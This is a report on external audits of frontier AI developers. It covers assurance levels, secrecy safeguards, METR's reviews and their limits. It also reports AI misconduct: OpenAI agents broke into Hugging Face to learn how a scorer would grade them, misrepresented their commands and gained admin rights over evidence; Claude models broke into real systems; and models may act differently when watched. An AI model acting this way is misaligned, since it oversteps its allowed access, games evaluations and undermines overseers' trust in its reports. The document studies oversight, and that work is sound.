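Staff can tell an auditor which records to distrust, but they may prefer not to. Homewood and colleagues mention fear of retaliation and the belief that speaking up will change nothing. They also describe a "code of silence", in which colleagues agree, sometimes without saying so, to keep problems to themselves. They cite a study in which people were more willing to act dishonestly as a group when they shared a reward. At a frontier developer, the shared reward could be a successful release or a rising company valuation.

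The company's lawyers may also worry that if an audit records that managers knew of a danger and did nothing, a court might later treat that record as evidence of negligence. Employees who have signed confidentiality agreements may be unsure whether they are allowed to answer an auditor's questions.

Anonymous surveys and private interviews can help, but anonymity is hard to protect on a small team. Only two testers at Larkfield knew that the score belonged to an older version, so a report that quoted "a tester" would narrow the source to those two. The auditor could interview everyone on the team to hide who had talked, then use the tip to find the mismatch in the logs and cite only the logs in the published finding.

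Clear legal terms would remove some of the uncertainty. Homewood and colleagues recommend strong whistleblower protection and want managers to explain what confidentiality agreements cover and what employees should share with reviewers. Larkfield could tell staff in writing that they may answer any question from the auditor and that it will not treat their answers as a breach of contract. Whistleblower laws in California and Illinois are a fallback, but an employee who expects to need a lawyer will probably say less.

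Homewood and colleagues also suggest bonuses for compliance and penalties for noncompliance. The bonuses could backfire if they depend on a clean audit, since the whole team would then have a reason to keep quiet about problems. Rewarding people for reporting problems early would be safer.

### What a developer could lose

Developers have good reason to worry about leaks. A rival or hostile government that stole a model's weights would gain a model that was very expensive to train. A company's training methods are harder to protect, because an auditor can remember them without copying a file. That auditor may later work for a competitor, and just learning that one expensive method failed could save the competitor months.

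Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused through third parties at publicly traded firms between 2000 and 2020, or about twelve a year. These incidents show that the danger is real, but the count covers third parties in general, so it can't be used to estimate how often an audit leads to a leak.

Homewood and colleagues' main example is the theft of customer data from the bank Capital One. They say that an insider at Amazon Web Services, which hosted the data, noticed a misconfiguration during a security compliance review and later exploited it. The US Justice Department, however, said that a former Amazon employee found the weakness with a scanning tool she had built. If the department is right, the case is poor evidence about audits, though a dishonest reviewer could certainly exploit a weakness found during a review.

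Attackers can steal developers' secrets from even an honest auditor. An auditor that holds secrets from several developers is an attractive target, and it may have a much smaller security budget than they do. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models in March and used a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses and increased its security spending.

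Outside tests can harm people with no connection to the developer. Britain's AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents took sustained action against real people, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It has since tightened internet access and now monitors tests as they run. An auditor who only reads records and interviews staff does not create this risk.

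Audits can improve security too, since an outsider may find a weakness before a thief does. Banks and cloud providers routinely let private firms review their security, and Anthropic already holds an outside certification for information security. Homewood and colleagues think the security benefits of compliance reviews may outweigh the risks. That seems plausible for an audit based on records and interviews, but less certain for one that requires access to the model's weights. Homewood and colleagues believe that making such access safe will require better technology for studying a model without being able to copy it.

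### Ways to protect secrets

Most of the ways to protect secrets come from industries that already admit outsiders. A developer can first vet auditors much as it vets new employees. It can keep sensitive papers in a reading room on its premises, where auditors check documents in and out and cannot remove copies. It can escort visitors and keep them away from unrelated work. It can also log every file an auditor opens, which discourages browsing and helps investigators trace a leak. Charnock and colleagues also suggest cooling-off periods, during which a former auditor may not take certain jobs.

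These measures can weaken an audit if the developer applies them carelessly. The company can also learn what the auditor suspects from a log of opened files, so at Larkfield a security officer should hold the log and keep it from the release team. An escort should not sit in on private interviews.

Splitting duties limits what any one auditor could leak. One person might see the biological test questions, another the security arrangements, and a third the computing records. But this makes abstraction errors more likely, because nobody sees the whole company. At least one trusted person needs enough access to notice when the separate findings don't fit together. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which only part of the team sees the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

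They also suggest that AI could summarise or analyse material too sensitive for the auditors to read. A program might search a year of Larkfield's messages for complaints about testing and report only those. The auditor would have to trust the program, but this would be difficult if Larkfield had supplied it.

Evaluators also need their own safeguards for confidential information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers working on an unreleased model know about it, and they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". New staff practise deflecting awkward questions. The rules also cover leaks that are easy to overlook, such as a revealing calendar entry on a meeting-room display, or a denial that METR has access to a particular model, which lets people work out by elimination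 which models it does have.

METR has a SOC 2 Type I certification, which means an outside examiner has assessed the design of its security controls at a single point in time. A Type II examination would also test whether the controls worked over several months. A developer could reasonably ask for one before sharing its most valuable secrets.

### The terms on which developers admit outsiders

According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually grant access through individual contracts that the public rarely sees, and can influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. When it announced its partnership with Accenture in September 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

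Anthropic published some of its own terms in October. The METR team receives company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages employees to talk to the team as they would to colleagues who work on similar risks. A Ukrainian news report, Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, also describes the publication rules. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, without revealing what Anthropic removed.

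Anthropic had a much broader right to redact a report published three weeks later. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR began that work in August, so it and Anthropic may have agreed on the terms before Anthropic announced the narrower ones. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is a legitimate concern.

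METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose how far they relied on redacted evidence. In its earlier work with four developers, each company similarly approved which non-public evidence could appear in the report but had no editorial control. These terms prevent a developer from rewriting an unwelcome conclusion, but they leave readers unable to check much of the reasoning behind it.

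Researchers and evaluators have proposed firmer terms. Under Charnock and colleagues' proposal, a developer would have to give evaluators any information they request or tell them its specific reason for refusing. It would have only a narrow right to redact, and could not hide a finding just because it was unfavourable. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose the terms of their access. It also calls for each developer to admit several organisations and let them publish their disagreements, which would limit the influence of any one friendly evaluator.

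The developer still chooses which auditors to admit. Anthropic selected METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and the White House accord leaves each company to hire its own auditor. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has granted METR. Anthropic's chief executive compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank cannot choose or dismiss its supervisor.

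A developer could give up some of this power voluntarily. It could admit evaluators for a fixed term and let them publish their account if it ended the arrangement early. It could also let someone other than management choose them. Anthropic lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust approve the outside reviewers of certain Risk Reports, and it could let the Trust approve embedded evaluators too.

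## How much confidence could an audit give?

One auditor might spend a week reading the policies of the fictional developer Larkfield, and another might spend a year inside the company. Both could report that Larkfield followed its safety framework, but the second report would deserve much more confidence. Accountants tell readers how thorough an audit was by stating one of two levels of assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels for audits of frontier AI developers. Audits at the lower two levels can catch mistakes, but they are unlikely to catch a company that tries to deceive its auditor.

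### The two levels accountants use

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) is a standard for auditing subjects other than past finances, such as a company's carbon emissions. It defines "engagement risk" as the risk that an auditor reaches an inappropriate conclusion about information that is materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, the auditor must reduce this risk to an "acceptably low level". For limited assurance, the auditor may accept a higher risk but must still do enough to raise readers' confidence by more than a trivial amount. The definitions give no percentage for either level.

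The auditor words the conclusion differently at each level. With reasonable assurance, Larkfield's auditor would write, "In our opinion, Larkfield followed its framework." With limited assurance, the conclusion would be, "Nothing came to our attention to indicate that Larkfield materially departed from its framework." The second wording gives much less assurance. Larkfield tested an outdated version of one of its twelve releases, and an auditor who never opened the test log could truthfully say that nothing had come up.

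Auditors usually reach limited assurance by doing fewer or different tests, or by using smaller samples, according to *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, a guide from the British accountancy body ICAEW. They don't use a looser definition of what is material. Limited and reasonable assurance both always leave some risk that the auditor's conclusion is wrong.

Limited-assurance reports also vary in how much confidence they give. When accountants review a listed company's half-year results, they mostly question managers and look for surprising figures. ICAEW explains that this light check gives some confidence because the accountants have already audited the company and its bookkeeping has built-in cross-checks. A carbon footprint that one employee worked out on a spreadsheet has neither advantage, so the same check gives less confidence. The first audits of safety frameworks will probably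 be closer to the carbon footprint case, since the auditors will have no earlier audit to build on.

### Four levels for frontier AI

Brundage and colleagues published their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026. At each higher level, the auditor sees more, stays longer and takes less on trust. The last column of the table gives their estimate of when auditors could work at each level.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | What it can rule out | Readiness |
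| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through its interface, with filters on or off; some internal information | Tests for dangerous capabilities; limited red-teaming; interviews with key staff | Dangers that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Possible now, with early pilots |
| AAL-2: moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of logs; computing records; safety cases; records of decisions and incidents | Rerunning some of the company's tests; checking that the audited model is the deployed one; interviews across departments | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
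| AAL-3: high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Continuous monitoring; review of major decisions as they happen | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4: very high | Continuous | Full access for several audit teams; logs that reveal tampering | Checks on the hardware itself; unannounced inspections; rewards for whistleblowers | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

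The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assumed that significant investment would begin soon.

For a compliance audit, the step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most. At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on formal statements by company staff. If Larkfield stated that it tested every model before release, the auditor would probably accept this unless another document contradicted it. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and would probably compare the test log with the release log. In one example of an AAL-2 finding, the auditors reran the company's capability tests and "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". The AAL-1 example covers only a model's abilities, not the company's compliance. In it, a three-week evaluation found no evidence of reliable help with new kinds of cyberattack. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other fields would not call an AAL-1 engagement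 an audit.

They nevertheless recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for all frontier AI, meaning systems no more than a year behind the best. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the leading firms, which might, for example, be those that in the past year produced a system within three months of the state of the art. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

### Has any audit reached AAL-2?

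No developer or auditor appears to have announced a compliance audit at AAL-2 by early December 2026. Brundage's institute, AVERI, does not appear to have published results from its planned pilot audits.

METR's recent work at Anthropic comes closest. From August to October 2026, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. For one part of this study, the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. The length and access would roughly suit AAL-2. But METR examined one kind of risk and did not check whether Anthropic had kept the rest of its commitments.

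Two other METR exercises fall further short. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered four developers, but it assessed them over one month, whereas AAL-2 takes several. In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 through the model's interface, with some information from Anthropic, including a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. That level of access is close to AAL-1. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text.

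METR's team inside Anthropic may eventually examine the company in more depth. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. An auditor with that knowledge and the authority to examine anything would be closer to AAL-3 than AAL-2. The arrangement began only in October, so it is too early to place it on the scale.

The White House accord will not necessarily lead other developers to go beyond AAL-1, because the commitments that Stan lists set no level of assurance for the external auditors. A three-week review of one model would apparently satisfy those commitments.

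### Mistakes and deception

Larkfield's testers honestly recorded which version they had tested, so an AAL-2 auditor could find the mistake by comparing the fingerprints in the two logs. If a tester had instead copied the final version's fingerprint into the test log, the logs would match and the release would appear to have been properly tested. Rerunning the test on the final model might still expose the lie by producing a different score, but only if the auditor happened to choose that release.

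Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this limit. At AAL-2, auditors assume that the areas they sample are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them. At AAL-3, Larkfield would keep logs with a cryptographic record of their origin, which would make the tester's trick much harder. Even an AAL-3 auditor could miss a deception in which several people colluded or someone tampered with the monitoring system.

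METR's reviewers have acknowledged the same weakness in their own work. After completing the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), they said their practices would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies, each has a 20% chance of a material breach, so about 200 have one. Auditors check every company and never raise a false alarm. The roughly 800 companies without a breach all get a clean result, as do the companies whose breaches the auditors miss.

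| Share of breaches caught | Caught | Missed | Clean results | Chance of a breach after a clean result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 80 | 120 | 920 | 120/920, about 13% |
| 90% | 180 | 20 | 820 | 20/820, about 2% |
| 10%, because of deception | 20 | 180 | 980 | 180/980, about 18% |

With a catch rate of *c*, the chance of a breach after a clean result is

0.2 × (1 − *c*) / (1 − 0.2 × *c*)

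Before the audit, a reader would have put the chance of a breach at 20%. A clean result from the weakest audit lowers that estimate by less than two percentage points. The reader is most misled when a company deceives an audit that normally catches 90% of breaches. After a clean result, the reader believes the chance of a breach is 2%, when it is really 18%.

Real breaches would include both mistakes and breaches that companies hide. Suppose that 150 of the 200 breaches are mistakes and 50 are hidden, and that the audit catches 90% of the mistakes but 10% of the hidden breaches. It would miss 15 mistakes and 45 hidden breaches, so 60 of the 860 companies with a clean result, or about 7%, would have a breach. That is much better than the 20% before the audit, but the hidden share of breaches would rise from a quarter to three quarters of those that remain.

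How much a clean result should reassure someone also depends on what they believed beforehand. A critic who thinks half of all developers are in breach would still put the chance that the audited developer is in breach at about 38% after a clean result, if the audit catches 40% of breaches. If it catches 90%, the critic would put the chance at 9%. Brundage and colleagues accept that a very sceptical reader would not rely even on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

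Nobody appears to have measured the catch rate for any of the four levels. Brundage and colleagues define the levels by what auditors see and do, and auditors who see more presumably catch more. A developer's board could test this by secretly planting a few false records before an audit and counting how many the auditor found. The proposal does include attempts to defeat the verification system at AAL-4.

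### Why conclusions expire

Some findings remain true indefinitely, such as a finding that Larkfield's officer signed on 3 February. But a finding that Larkfield's model cannot help a novice make a pathogen may become false as soon as the company lets the model browse the web.

A finding can go out of date before it is published. METR's observations about Claude Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September, but METR published them on 9 November, nearly seven weeks later. By then, it had released a fuller assessment of Anthropic that drew on much more internal information, and it referred readers to that report for its broader view.

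Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification" to keep track of the conditions on which findings depend. Each certificate defines which changes, for example to the model, its safety settings or the way customers reach it, are large enough to need a new review. After such a change, the certificate is flagged or downgraded until the auditor has reviewed the change. Larkfield's certificate might apply only while the model has no web access. If Larkfield added a browser in March, customers would see that the biological finding was under review, while the finding about the officer's signature would stand.

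Other industries have similar rules. Companies with an information-security certificate must keep their controls working continuously and correct weaknesses as conditions change. An aviation organisation must apply to amend its approval if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements.

AI developers make changes far more often. Suppose Larkfield changes a filter, a tool or the model's instructions once a week, and each review takes two weeks. Reviewing a year's changes would take 104 weeks, so the certificate would always be under review and customers would soon ignore the warning. Auditors therefore need a rule for which changes matter, but the field has not agreed on how large a change in a model's abilities should trigger a new review. Brundage and colleagues also warn auditors against overreacting.

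Someone also has to notice the change. Brundage and colleagues want companies to tell auditors about changes in advance, but a dishonest company could stay silent and keep its certificate. This is one reason for continuous automated monitoring. Even at AAL-2, the auditor would build a statistical signature of the audited model, for example from how often it gives each answer to a fixed set of questions. The auditor could then ask the public model the same questions and look for differences.

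Monitoring is also limited because models can behave differently when they detect a tester. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors need a way to sample a model's behaviour without the model detecting that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce doubted the value of having people evaluate random conversations, because this does not let them anticipate new problems. His objection is weaker for compliance audits, because an auditor checking only whether the filters are still on can use ordinary traffic.

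### Can readers tell the levels apart?

The boundary between AAL-1 and AAL-2 is blurred, because an AAL-1 audit can last "a small number of months" and an AAL-2 audit lasts "months (at least)". Real reviews also mix features from different levels. METR's one-month exercise, for example, covered four developers' internal models but was too short for AAL-2. On a strict reading it belongs at AAL-1, along with reviews based on far less access. AAL-1 would then cover as wide a range as the accountants' limited assurance.

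Access is also an imperfect measure of what an auditor learns. Chiodo argues that an auditor with a million documents can accomplish as little as one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. The AALs partly address this by requiring interviews at every level, but an auditor could meet that requirement by interviewing ten people the company had chosen and coached.

A single label can also hide differences within one audit. Larkfield's auditor might check all twelve signatures but take the company's word for the computing records. The finding about the signatures would then deserve nearly complete confidence, and the finding about the computing records very little. A confidence level for each finding would be more informative than one for the whole report.

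Readers would probably infer too much from the labels. Accountants have only two levels of assurance, and ICAEW's *Limited vs reasonable assurance* (2024) reports that people often misunderstand the difference between them. The four numbered AALs could also mislead customers into thinking that a company with an AAL-2 audit is safer than one with an AAL-1 audit. The level describes the auditor's confidence, and an auditor can be highly confident that a company's safeguards are terrible. ICAEW advises auditors who give limited assurance to describe their work in plain English, because the label alone conveys so little. That advice would also suit AAL audits, whose reports could say, for example, "We spent three weeks testing one model and did not check the company's records."

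### Do auditors need a new scale?

Little published criticism addresses the AALs by name, but Shea Brown's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (2026) objects to the general idea. Brown argues that ISAE 3000 already covers independence, evidence, reports and levels of assurance, and that reinventing them wastes time and could produce something weaker. He thinks the field should instead work on criteria for judging AI systems. His firm, BABL AI, certifies AI auditors and lobbied for the EU to adopt the existing approach, so he has an interest in the outcome.

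Brown's best evidence comes from the audits of online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act. The European Commission modelled these audits on ISAE 3000 and required reasonable assurance. According to Brown, the large accounting firms could handle questions about procedure, such as whether a platform had followed its stated policies, but struggled to assess how the algorithms behaved because they had few criteria for judging that behaviour.

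That experience is encouraging for compliance audits of safety frameworks, which largely concern procedure. An accounting firm could probably give reasonable assurance on whether Larkfield's officer signed every release, and it wouldn't need to wait for a new scale to do so. Commitments about a model's behaviour would be harder to audit, because a model might refuse a dangerous request 99 times and comply the next time. Brown points out that an AI system's outputs vary from one run to the next, and that nobody has settled how many an auditor should sample.

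Unlike the accountants' levels, the AALs list what each kind of audit would miss. The international standard covers intentional misstatements as well as mistakes, and it requires auditors to be sceptical. But a reader cannot tell from the words "reasonable assurance" whether the auditor could have spotted a falsified log or a hidden training run. An auditor could combine the two systems by giving the conclusion in the accountants' form and then stating which deceptions the work could not have detected.

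Another proposal, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), divides assurance into three layers: the model, the technical and organisational systems around it, and the governance processes that authorise and constrain its use. The proposal concerns a company's own auditors, but external auditors could also rate each layer separately instead of giving a single overall label. Larkfield's report might then give moderate assurance on governance and limited assurance on the model.

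### Is "treaty-grade" assurance attainable?

Brundage and colleagues call AAL-4 "treaty-grade" because they took the idea from arms control, where countries that distrust each other need to verify agreements. They think governments may eventually need AAL-4 to check cooperation on AI safety between the United States and China. The auditors would have to detect cheating by an opponent with plenty of money and skill.

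This would take much more than a longer audit. Auditors would use hardware that can prove which software it is running, and would destroy sample chips to check for tampering. Several teams would work separately, with "no shared dependencies". If two teams each catch half of all breaches and their misses are unrelated, together they catch three quarters. A second team would not help catch a breach hidden by a falsified log that both teams rely on.

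Some of the technology exists in early form. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tested software that lets a company and an evaluator each protect their secrets during an evaluation. It ran in secure enclaves, which are sealed areas of a chip that outsiders cannot inspect. As of January 2026, they had used it only on small systems that were not in production. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a recap by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a meeting in May of more than 100 researchers and engineers working on such problems. They discussed physical sensors as well as zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, and recomputation, in which an inspector reruns recorded work to check whether the result matches.

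Auditors could use these methods before AAL-4 as a whole is ready. Larkfield could keep its test results in a tamper-evident log without admitting foreign inspectors, which would make the tester's copied fingerprint much harder to hide. The complete system also needs governments, perhaps several, to take part and agree on who may inspect what, so late 2027 looks optimistic even if the technology is ready. Brundage and colleagues accept that AAL-4 would still leave some risk, since a company might find an unforeseen way to evade the audit or an unknown flaw in the cryptography.

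## What have outside reviews of frontier developers shown so far?

No developer appears to have published a completed outside review of whether it followed its safety framework. Anthropic has promised roughly yearly reviews and G42 annual audits, but neither seems to have released a result. Either company may have commissioned a review and kept it private.

Outsiders have published many other reviews of frontier developers, much of this work by METR. They have mostly examined what models can do and whether a company's arguments about risk are convincing. In doing so, they have handled confidential records, interviewed staff and publicly disagreed with the company that gave them access.

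### What outsiders have examined

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published at least fifteen reviews of frontier developers, counting those on METR's list of updates and others it published separately. They fall into these groups:

| Main question | Reviews |
| --- | --- |
| Is the company's own argument about risk convincing? | 5 |
| What can a particular model do? | 4 |
| How well does the company monitor its AI agents? | 2 |
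| How large is a risk inside one or more companies? | 2 |
| Did the company design its tests well? | 1 |
| What happened in a particular incident? | 1 |
| Did the company follow its safety framework? | 0 |

Ten of the fifteen concern Anthropic alone, four concern OpenAI, and one covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together.

Other outside evaluators seem to have had, if anything, less access than METR. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that current practice reached, at best, AAL-1, the lowest of their four levels of assurance. Most outsiders relied on public information, which rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld a negative finding.

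METR's work on Claude Mythos 5.1 was a typical model evaluation that tested how well the model could do AI research. The access and editing terms were much the same as for METR's later evaluation of Mythos 5.2. According to METR (2026), Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, and METR had ten business days to test the model through its interface. METR did the work unpaid. An evaluator could not tell from this evidence whether Anthropic's staff had completed every step that the company's framework required before release.

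### Inside OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, to analyse the incident, Fortune (2026) reported. Two people from METR and one from Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. The results appeared on 26 August in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

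OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on an unauthorised message board, along with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. The investigators also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They had seven questions to answer, including what the agents did, why they did it, and whether they tried to hide it. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how an automated scorer would grade their work.

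For anyone planning a compliance audit, how the investigators handled the evidence is at least as useful as what they found. They began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some overlapping with the first set, from agents that had used the board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. An auditor could check the fictional Larkfield's test log in the same way, by tracing each released model back to its test.

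The investigators also had to consider whether the agents had altered the evidence. In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents had deliberately misrepresented which command they ran. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. But OpenAI had also said that agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the message board by 19 July, and OpenAI did not copy the board's contents until 20 July. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had changed the messages in a way that mattered, but they could not rule it out. Auditors already have to consider whether staff might falsify a log, and at a frontier developer they may also have to consider whether the company's AI agents might.

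Three people could not read all this material in six days, or even six weeks, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. One of these analysis agents missed a large amount of data, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had. Auditors will probably need AI to review records on this scale, but it would be safer to use a model from another company and check a sample of its work by hand.

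OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private report, so the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond the redactions they had noted. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

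OpenAI published its own account the same day and wrote that the outside assessment had informed its analysis. But the investigators had not seen that account beforehand, and their assignment did not include checking it.

### Five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's most common kind of review has been of Anthropic's written assessments of how dangerous its models are. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the first, a pilot, as practice for duties that the company's policy might impose later. "Sabotage" here means harmful actions a model takes on its own that could contribute to a catastrophe.

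| Published | What METR reviewed | What METR could see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Pilot report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Redacted and unredacted drafts, internal materials, written answers, staff interviews |
| March 2026 | Report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report and other materials |
| May 2026 | Section on automated research in the February 2026 Risk Report | Extra non-public materials, including some from an earlier review |
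| 20 October 2026 | Section on misalignment in the August 2026 Risk Report | The internal version of the report only |
| 5 November 2026 | Section on automated research in the August 2026 Risk Report | A private version of the report and extensive internal data |

In each case, Anthropic wrote the argument and METR judged it. This is much quicker than having an outsider build an assessment from scratch, but the outsider starts from the evidence the company chose to include. A reviewer who sees only the report can find weak inferences but would struggle to find false statements.

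METR agreed with the pilot's conclusion that the risk of sabotage was very low. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered the next report, found the evidence generally clear but identified some places where more analysis would help.

The May review was much more critical. Anthropic had argued that there was very low catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. This does not mean the risk was high, since a poorly supported claim can still be true. METR published the criticism even though it needs Anthropic's cooperation, and Anthropic continued to work with METR afterward.

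The November review came closest to assessing compliance. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. A compliance auditor would also have asked who at Anthropic decided whether the models had crossed it, what evidence they had at the time, and what the policy required if they were wrong.

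An auditor might have struggled to give a firm answer. According to METR, much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted from the accompanying assessment had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. The auditor could fairly report that Anthropic had followed its decision procedure and that the decision itself was debatable.

Anthropic's control over publication varied. For the review of 20 October, the company could veto the whole text or redact any part of it, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company's comments, without altering its conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but the public might never learn of a review that a company vetoed, so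 the published reviews can't show how often companies block publication.

### What changed afterwards

Anthropic prepared changes to at least two of its reports while METR was reviewing them. For the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) reviewed both the 11 February version and a revised version it received on 3 March. In May, METR (2026) published its original review of a second report and an updated review that covered changes it expected Anthropic to make. The updated review still concluded that the report did not adequately support its case. Both times, METR explained how its two reviews differed.

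The clearest practical benefit came before METR had reached a verdict. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them through an AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff collecting transcripts for METR in August found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

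The fourth incident is some evidence from a frontier developer for the claim by Homewood and colleagues that companies do better when they expect a review. But it is only one case, and it concerns finding a problem rather than keeping a commitment. It also shows that a company can overlook records, so an auditor should not assume that a list is complete just because the company compiled it honestly.

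Outsiders have also given OpenAI findings to act on. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses. A year earlier, METR published its recommendations on OpenAI's safety tests for gpt-oss, an openly released model, and described how the company followed up. A company that makes improvements after a review might have made them anyway, and there is no comparison group of developers that admitted no outsiders.

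### What the developers' choices left out

These reviews are strong evidence that compliance audits are practical. Outsiders have already worked on company premises, read unredacted documents, questioned staff and traced records back to their source. An auditor comparing Larkfield's test log with its releases would need less material than the Hugging Face investigators received.

But OpenAI chose those investigators, and it set the dates and the questions. The period ran from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. In a shorter post with the same title as the report, Greenblatt (2026) lists what the agreement excluded:

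- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- how far the agents had compromised its systems
- whether its own investigation and planned fixes were any good.

The investigators had no remit to examine the agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training, which had been going on since May, or their continued attacks on OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July.

A compliance auditor would have started with several of the excluded subjects. Most of the agents ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The auditor would have asked whether OpenAI had assessed this prototype under its Preparedness Framework, which safeguards the assessment required, and whether those safeguards were in place when the agents started work. No outsider appears to have published the answers.

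The scope may have been narrow for good reasons. OpenAI was still investigating, and three people with a few days were more likely to answer seven questions well than twenty. The investigators praised the company for bringing them in early and sharing more data when asked. But the public cannot treat their report as a judgement on how OpenAI managed the risk.

A reviewer who depends on invitations may also become more cautious. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they were aware their work might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents. They said this had affected some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. Readers can't tell how much the caution mattered.

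METR ran a pilot with four developers in early 2026. The companies had no right to approve the report on the industry as a whole, which METR considered a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But METR warned that the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability".

The commentator thezvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can request outside reviews, had not requested one of the August 2026 report. METR therefore seems to have conducted its two reviews of that report at Anthropic's invitation.

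Published reviews are also a poor guide to which developer is safest. They describe more weaknesses at Anthropic than at most of its rivals, largely because Anthropic has allowed so many METR reviews. None of METR's fifteen reviews covered xAI, so they contain no findings against it.

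## Who would pay, and could the auditors stay independent?

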